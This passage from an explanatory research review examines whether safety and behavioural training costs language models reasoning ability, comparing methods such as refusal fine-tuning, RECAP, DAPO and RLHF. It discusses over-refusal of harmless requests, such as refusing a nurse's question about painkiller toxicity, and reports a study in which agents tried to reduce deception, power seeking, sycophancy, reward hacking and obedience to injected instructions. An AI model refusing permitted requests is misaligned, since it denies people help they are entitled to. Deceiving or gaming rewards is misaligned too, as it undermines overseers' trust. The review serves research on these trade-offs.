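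The method worked only when the supplied reasoning was flawed. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning instead, the Llama model ended up less safe than with DAPO, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning. Supplying flawed reasoning with every harmful request also worked less well than supplying it with half of them, since the model got no practice at starting safely by itself.

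The team tested persistence by repeating an attack up to three times. RECAP's safety score fell from 98.7 to 97.4 per cent, while DAPO's fell from 79.2 to 69.7 per cent. This is good evidence that RECAP's safety holds up within a conversation, but the main experiments don't test whether it survives further training.

### Refusing harmless requests

In the same table, the Llama model's helpfulness on harmless requests fell by 12 points after SFT on STAR-1, while its scores on MATH and GSM8K rose slightly. DAPO had much the same effect. A study that reported only those two benchmarks would have found no damage from either method. AIME accuracy fell from 70.0 to 66.7 per cent after both kinds of training, but that is a difference of only one problem in 30.

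Maths benchmarks can't detect over-refusal because their problems don't sound dangerous. A model that scores well on them might still refuse to tell a nurse how much of a common painkiller is toxic. To her, that refusal is a loss of ability, even if the model could work out the answer.

Narrow updates may be especially prone to making a model refuse harmless requests. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their refusal directions made a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. A dataset such as DirectRefusal, which contains only harmful questions, gives the model no examples of requests it should answer. Harmless examples help but aren't always enough. DAPO used the same 1,000 harmless requests as RECAP and still made the Llama model refuse more harmless requests.

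Lee and colleagues counted over-refusal in ThinkSafe's safety score, but Niu's team and Xue and Mirzasoleiman used no benchmark designed to measure it.

### Safety tests that the low-tax studies left out

A safety test that uses only plain harmful requests can also miss differences between models. In Peng's experiments, Qwen 14B was equally safe on these requests after DAPO and after RECAP, but the two versions were 14 points apart on jailbreak prompts. So if a method shows no tax but was tested only on plain requests, the safety it produced may be shallow.

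Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreak tests as "out of scope". They argue that resisting jailbreaks usually takes defences beyond safety fine-tuning, such as separate classifiers. This fairly describes how developers protect deployed systems, but Qi's and Peng's results show that fine-tuning can also make a large difference. Niu and colleagues also left jailbreaks out of their HarmBench test, though the requests in ALERT were adversarial.

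LoRA's smaller loss of reasoning is therefore hard to interpret. The rank-1 models refused plain harmful requests about as often as the fully trained ones, but they may have been easier to jailbreak or quicker to lose their safety in later fine-tuning. Full training on the same short refusals could have left models just as vulnerable, in which case LoRA would have preserved reasoning without weakening safety. Comparing the two kinds of model on jailbreak prompts, before and after the same harmless fine-tuning, would show whether LoRA's safety is weaker.

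## Whether the results carry over to large models and to full RLHF

Refusal is only a small part of what developers want from behavioural training. They also train for tone, honesty, helpfulness and, increasingly, conduct as agents that use software over many steps. If this broader training damages reasoning more than refusal training does, the newer methods may fail where developers most need them. Developers' leading models are also much larger than those in most of the experiments so far, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters. If the damage to reasoning shrinks as models grow, the largest models may have little need for the newer methods.

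### Early evidence that large models lose less

The idea that larger models avoid the tax is almost as old as RLHF for chat models. Askell, Bai and colleagues found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that modest alignment measures worked better on larger models and did not compromise their performance. Four months later, many of the same researchers tested RLHF itself in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They trained models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and averaged each model's accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion.

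When the prompt contained only the question, RLHF lowered the small models' scores and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. When the prompt also included a few solved examples, the two large models did as well as they had before RLHF. The team's answer to whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no", and it warned that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

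Judging by the difference between the two kinds of prompt, RLHF probably made the large models easier to test without making them more able. A base model given only a question may not continue with an answer. Solved examples show it what to do, and RLHF makes them unnecessary. Bai and colleagues point out that the multiple-choice format also favoured large models and hurt small ones.

They mention another possible reason for the small models' losses. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so a reward model trained on it may have scored small models' clumsier answers less reliably. In that case, some of the apparent effect of size came from the mismatch between the feedback data and the small models' answers.

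The team found the same pattern in programming, even though the feedback contained hardly any code. RLHF made small models worse at writing short Python functions and large ones better. The 52-billion-parameter model solved more problems after RLHF than before, whether it had one attempt at each or 100, which is some evidence that its answers stayed varied. However, putting a few code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

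None of these tests needs a long chain of reasoning. Model size alone doesn't explain the results. InstructGPT had up to 175 billion parameters, yet PPO lowered its score on HellaSwag, where Anthropic's large models improved.

### The argument for a negative tax

Some alignment researchers argue that the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that alignment training can make a model more capable. They point out that the chat version of GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model, and that developers adopted RLHF largely because they needed it to compete. If more techniques worked this way, commercial pressure would push developers towards safety instead of away from it.

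Critics reply that measuring usefulness here is almost the same as measuring alignment, since a model that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned. Suppose a base model attempts 40 per cent of the problems and solves half of those, scoring 20 per cent. After RLHF, it attempts every problem and solves 40 per cent. Its score has doubled, although it solves a smaller share of the problems it attempts.

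RLHF also trains helpfulness and harmlessness together. If a base model scores 60, a model trained only to be helpful scores 70 and a model trained for both scores 66, then RLHF as a whole raises the score by 6 points, but adding harmlessness training lowers it by 4. The first figure matters to someone deciding whether to use RLHF, and the second to someone deciding how much safety training to include. Bai and colleagues trained both kinds of model, but their main benchmark comparison is between the base models and those trained for both goals. Another objection is that a developer could have spent the same money on making the model more capable.

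The argument shows that behavioural training does not always lower a model's scores. But it applies less well to current reasoning models, which can usually follow instructions before the final behavioural training begins. By then, the model has already made most of the easy gains that come from attempting the task, and its long chain of thought gives the training more to disrupt.

### A proposed threshold at 3.5 billion parameters

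A recent study puts a number on the size at which the tax disappears. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, collected benchmark scores for 63 base models from 16 families. The study uses HellaSwag as its measure of reasoning and TruthfulQA as its measure of truthfulness, and compares each model with the next larger one in its family:

coupling = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score

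A negative coupling usually means that the larger model was better at HellaSwag but worse at TruthfulQA. From the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to the 7-billion-parameter one, the HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points but the TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1 per cent, so the coupling was zero. In the Pythia family, the coupling changed from negative to positive at about 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The change came at 0.12 billion in one family and at 7 billion in another. Some families trained on carefully selected data never had a negative coupling.

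The main comparison involves no alignment training, although Amin calls the negative range an alignment tax. It shows how two scores change as developers build larger base models, not how training a given model to behave differently changes either score. A plausible explanation is that TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which a model has to learn before it can repeat them. Earlier researchers had found that truthfulness can fall and then rise with model size. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, which is very different from solving a competition problem.

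The headline correlation of −0.989 across eight Pythia models is also weaker evidence than it looks. If one score rises steadily with size and another falls steadily, their correlation will be close to −1 whatever the cause. The eight models, which go up to 12 billion parameters, also include sizes above the threshold, where the two scores are supposed to rise together.

Amin found that the correlations became positive after dividing each score by the model's width, and suggests that narrow models lack the capacity to express both abilities. But dividing two scores by the same growing number makes them fall together. For example, if the scores stayed at 60 and 30 while the width grew from 1 to 2 to 3, the divided scores would be 60, 30, 20 and 30, 15, 10, which are perfectly correlated. Amin acknowledges this problem and relies on separate measurements of the models' output layers to support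 the capacity explanation.

The study's results don't show that size will keep helping, because the coupling weakened again between 30 and 72 billion parameters. In its sample of 34 leading models from 2024 to 2026, scores on GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, had a correlation of 0.72, but neither benchmark measures truthfulness. Most of the models that lost accuracy in the refusal experiments were also well above the threshold of 3.5 billion parameters.

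### Why broad training could cost more

There are still reasons to expect large models to lose less reasoning ability. Accidental overlap between directions should shrink as models gain dimensions, and Bai and colleagues cite evidence that larger models forget less during further training. A more capable model may also start closer to the desired behaviour, which would reduce the change that ThinkSafe's theory treats as unavoidable.

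But developers also change the behavioural training as their models grow. Huang and colleagues' refusal experiments used 1,000 examples. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), cite roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3 and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. Each additional behaviour could require another change to the model.

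Those changes may also be more complex than refusal. A refusal can be much the same whatever the request, but an honest answer depends on the facts, and good conduct as an agent depends on what the user has authorised and what the agent has already done. If a behaviour needs 50 independent directions, rank-1 LoRA can't represent it. Raising the rank would help, but surplus directions cause the damage in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory, and LoRA already did badly on some instruction-tuned models.

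Null-space projection faces a similar difficulty. Developers would have to record inputs from everything they wanted to protect, including long proofs, large programs and tool use, which would leave fewer directions for the new behaviour. Related behaviours might share directions, so the number needed might not grow in proportion to the number of behaviours, but experiments on refusal don't show how many full RLHF would need.

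Assigning credit to individual tokens also gets harder, because an agent may take hundreds of actions before it receives a reward. Making a model larger would not obviously help if the training goal itself is flawed because users prefer a worse answer. Five models, including GPT-4o, became less accurate on average after Ibrahim and colleagues trained them to be warmer.

### One model measured after each stage

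Developers can directly measure how much broad training harms reasoning by testing a model after each stage. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives such results for Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model. The first column of the table shows its scores after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The next stage taught it to answer either with or without a chain of thought, and the last was reinforcement learning on general tasks, including following instructions and using tools. All scores are for answers with a chain of thought.

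| Benchmark | After reasoning training | After combining the two modes | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

Arena-Hard compares answers to difficult user requests, and CounterFactQA, an in-house test, checks whether the model notices false premises in questions. The behavioural gains were large, but maths and programming scores fell by between two and three points. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised abilities. They knew about the loss during development and accepted it to make the model more versatile.

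The loss is small compared with the 31 points that s1.1-32B lost to short refusals. On AIME it is less than one problem in 30. The scores are too fine-grained to come from one attempt per problem, so the team must have averaged several. Most of the AIME loss came when the team combined the two modes, which isn't behavioural training in the usual sense. General training alone lowered the AIME score by half a point and the LiveCodeBench score by a point and a half.

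When the model answered without a chain of thought, general training instead raised its AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and its GPQA score from 50.4 to 54.6. If the training had simply erased mathematical knowledge, scores should have fallen in both modes. A change in how the model uses a long chain of thought fits the figures better, but the report includes no test of this.

A second experiment found no clear loss in reasoning. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to instruction-following, writing and decisions in realistic scenarios, without adding maths or science problems. The table gives accuracy before and after this training.

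| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 96.4 / 96.6 | 62.8 / 62.1 | 80.7 / 81.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 95.5 / 96.1 | 51.6 / 58.7 | 90.1 / 92.7 |

The first model's changes are too small to mean much. The second model's seven-point gain on GPQA is unlikely to reflect new scientific knowledge, since the training taught writing and instruction-following. The model may have learned to finish its answers or present them in the format the test requires. The Qwen model's starting scores are close to those its developers published for the finished version, so here too the experiment measures the effect of one more round of training after the developers' own.

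Both sets of results suggest that broad reinforcement learning can reduce accuracy much less than SFT on short refusals does. They come from models of about 30 billion parameters, and they don't cover calibration, the variety of solutions or whether the model follows a user's mistake partway through a problem.

### Automated researchers and a loose test for lost ability

The study by Chen and colleagues, a different team from those behind *S2T-RLHF* and *Retaining by Doing*, covers a much wider range of behaviours. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme and published it in August 2026. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters,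 and used the scores to choose what to try next. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Anthropic's summary states that Claude found these fixes "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix makes a weaker claim. Each trained model answered 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. The team rejected a method only if the 95 per cent interval for its score on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval.

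With 200 questions and an accuracy of 75 per cent, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so a method could lose nearly 12 points and still pass. Testing the difference directly would catch a loss of about 8.5 points, and comparing the two models' answers question by question could catch smaller ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

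MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten chosen methods, and GSM8K scores did so for seven. But the method for reward hacking lost 10 points on GSM8K, and IFEval scores fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single fall was large enough to fail the check, but all ten together are hard to attribute to chance, even though some of the runs shared a starting model.

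Another of the study's experiments suggests that a method that works for refusal may not work for other behaviours. ThinkSafe made models much safer with SFT on text they had written themselves. In this experiment, the agents tried to reduce sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter model. Using only SFT, they closed 4.5 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, even though they could choose any training data, including the model's own writing. Adding distillation from a teacher built from the same model raised this to 18.7 per cent. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4 per cent. Each figure comes from one search on one model, so the ranking needs to be replicated.

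The team also ran week-long searches on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. This time the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once, measured with Petri, an automated audit that uses one model to provoke misbehaviour in another. The team added a check for over-refusal. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the best attempt that passed every check scored 38.7, where 100 would mean removing all ten problems. All twelve attempts that scored higher made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The top four, with scores from 43.3 to 54.4, also failed the arithmetic check.

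At 72 billion parameters, the largest safety gains still came with less helpfulness and sometimes worse arithmetic. This is evidence against the idea that size alone removes the trade-off, though a longer search or a better method might have avoided it. The study also provides little evidence about full RLHF, because the time limit in the main experiments meant that the agents rarely tried reinforcement learning.

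In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. About 2,400 examples brought the checkpoint's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. If so little data can produce most of the behavioural gain in a leading model, the damage to reasoning might also be small, but the alignment score can't confirm this because it doesn't measure reasoning.

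### Why comparing releases does not help

New models usually beat the ones they replace on reasoning benchmarks, but this does not show that behavioural training has stopped harming reasoning. Between releases, developers change the pretraining data, the reasoning training and the behavioural training together, and often the model's size and design too. A large gain from better pretraining data and reasoning training can hide a loss from behavioural training.

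Qwen3-32B, for example, lost two to three points on both AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench during its last two rounds of training, but still finished ahead of QwQ-32B, the Qwen team's previous reasoning model. The finished model scored 81.4 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 79.5 for QwQ-32B, and 65.7 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 62.7. Someone comparing only the two finished models would see an improvement on both tests and miss the earlier loss.

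The same problem makes it hard to tell which change in training caused an improvement. Amin reports that reasoning and truthfulness were much more closely aligned inside Qwen3 1.7B than inside Qwen2.5 1.5B, and attributes this mainly to better training data. But Amin acknowledges that other parts of the training recipe also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

### A comparison that would settle it

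A decisive experiment would hold everything fixed except the behavioural training:

1. Start from one large model that has finished pretraining and reasoning training but has had little behavioural training.
2. Train copies of it on the same prompts with different methods, such as ordinary RLHF, null-space projection, low-rank updates, token-level credit and training on self-written answers. Methods that need a reward should all use the same one.
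3. Run each method at several strengths and save the model at many points, so that every method produces a frontier instead of a single result. Include a range of KL penalties for ordinary RLHF, and average its weights with the starting model's as a cheap alternative.
4. Give one more copy the same amount of extra training on reasoning alone, to show what the model could have reached.
5. Choose models from different methods that have made the same behavioural gain, then compare their reasoning.

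Matching methods on behavioural gain takes more than one safety score. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise against a single refusal benchmark, the winning methods improved scores on that benchmark but, on average, made almost no difference to scores on the other tests. Methods should therefore be matched on human preferences, resistance to jailbreaks, over-refusal and conduct in long agent tasks. Sycophancy should be left out of the matching and measured afterwards, because it is one way reasoning can go wrong.

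Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes a large test. Suppose two models each solve about 80 per cent of problems, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of two points. They would need about 6,300 problems per model if each model answered a separate set. About 2,000 would be enough if both models answered the same problems and exactly one model was right on 10 per cent of them. Thirty AIME problems are far too few, and even with a large enough test, researchers would have to repeat the training with several seeds.

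The other three measurements are fairly easy to make. For calibration, researchers can compare confidence with accuracy on the same problems. For sycophancy, they can add a user's wrong answer to each prompt and count how often the model adopts it. For variety, they can sample many solutions and count the problems the model solves at least once. Yang and colleagues did this with 64 attempts per problem after training an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and code. Reinforcement learning raised its average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent, but the share of problems solved at least once stayed at 90 per cent. From average accuracy alone, it would have seemed that the model could now solve problems it couldn't solve before.

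Researchers would then repeat the experiment on several sizes of the same model family. If ordinary RLHF reduced reasoning accuracy less in larger models and the differences between methods shrank, the newer techniques would matter less for the largest models. If the differences stayed the same, results from smaller models would be a reasonable guide to larger ones. If some methods preserved accuracy but all of them increased sycophancy equally, the shared reward would be the most likely cause of that increase.
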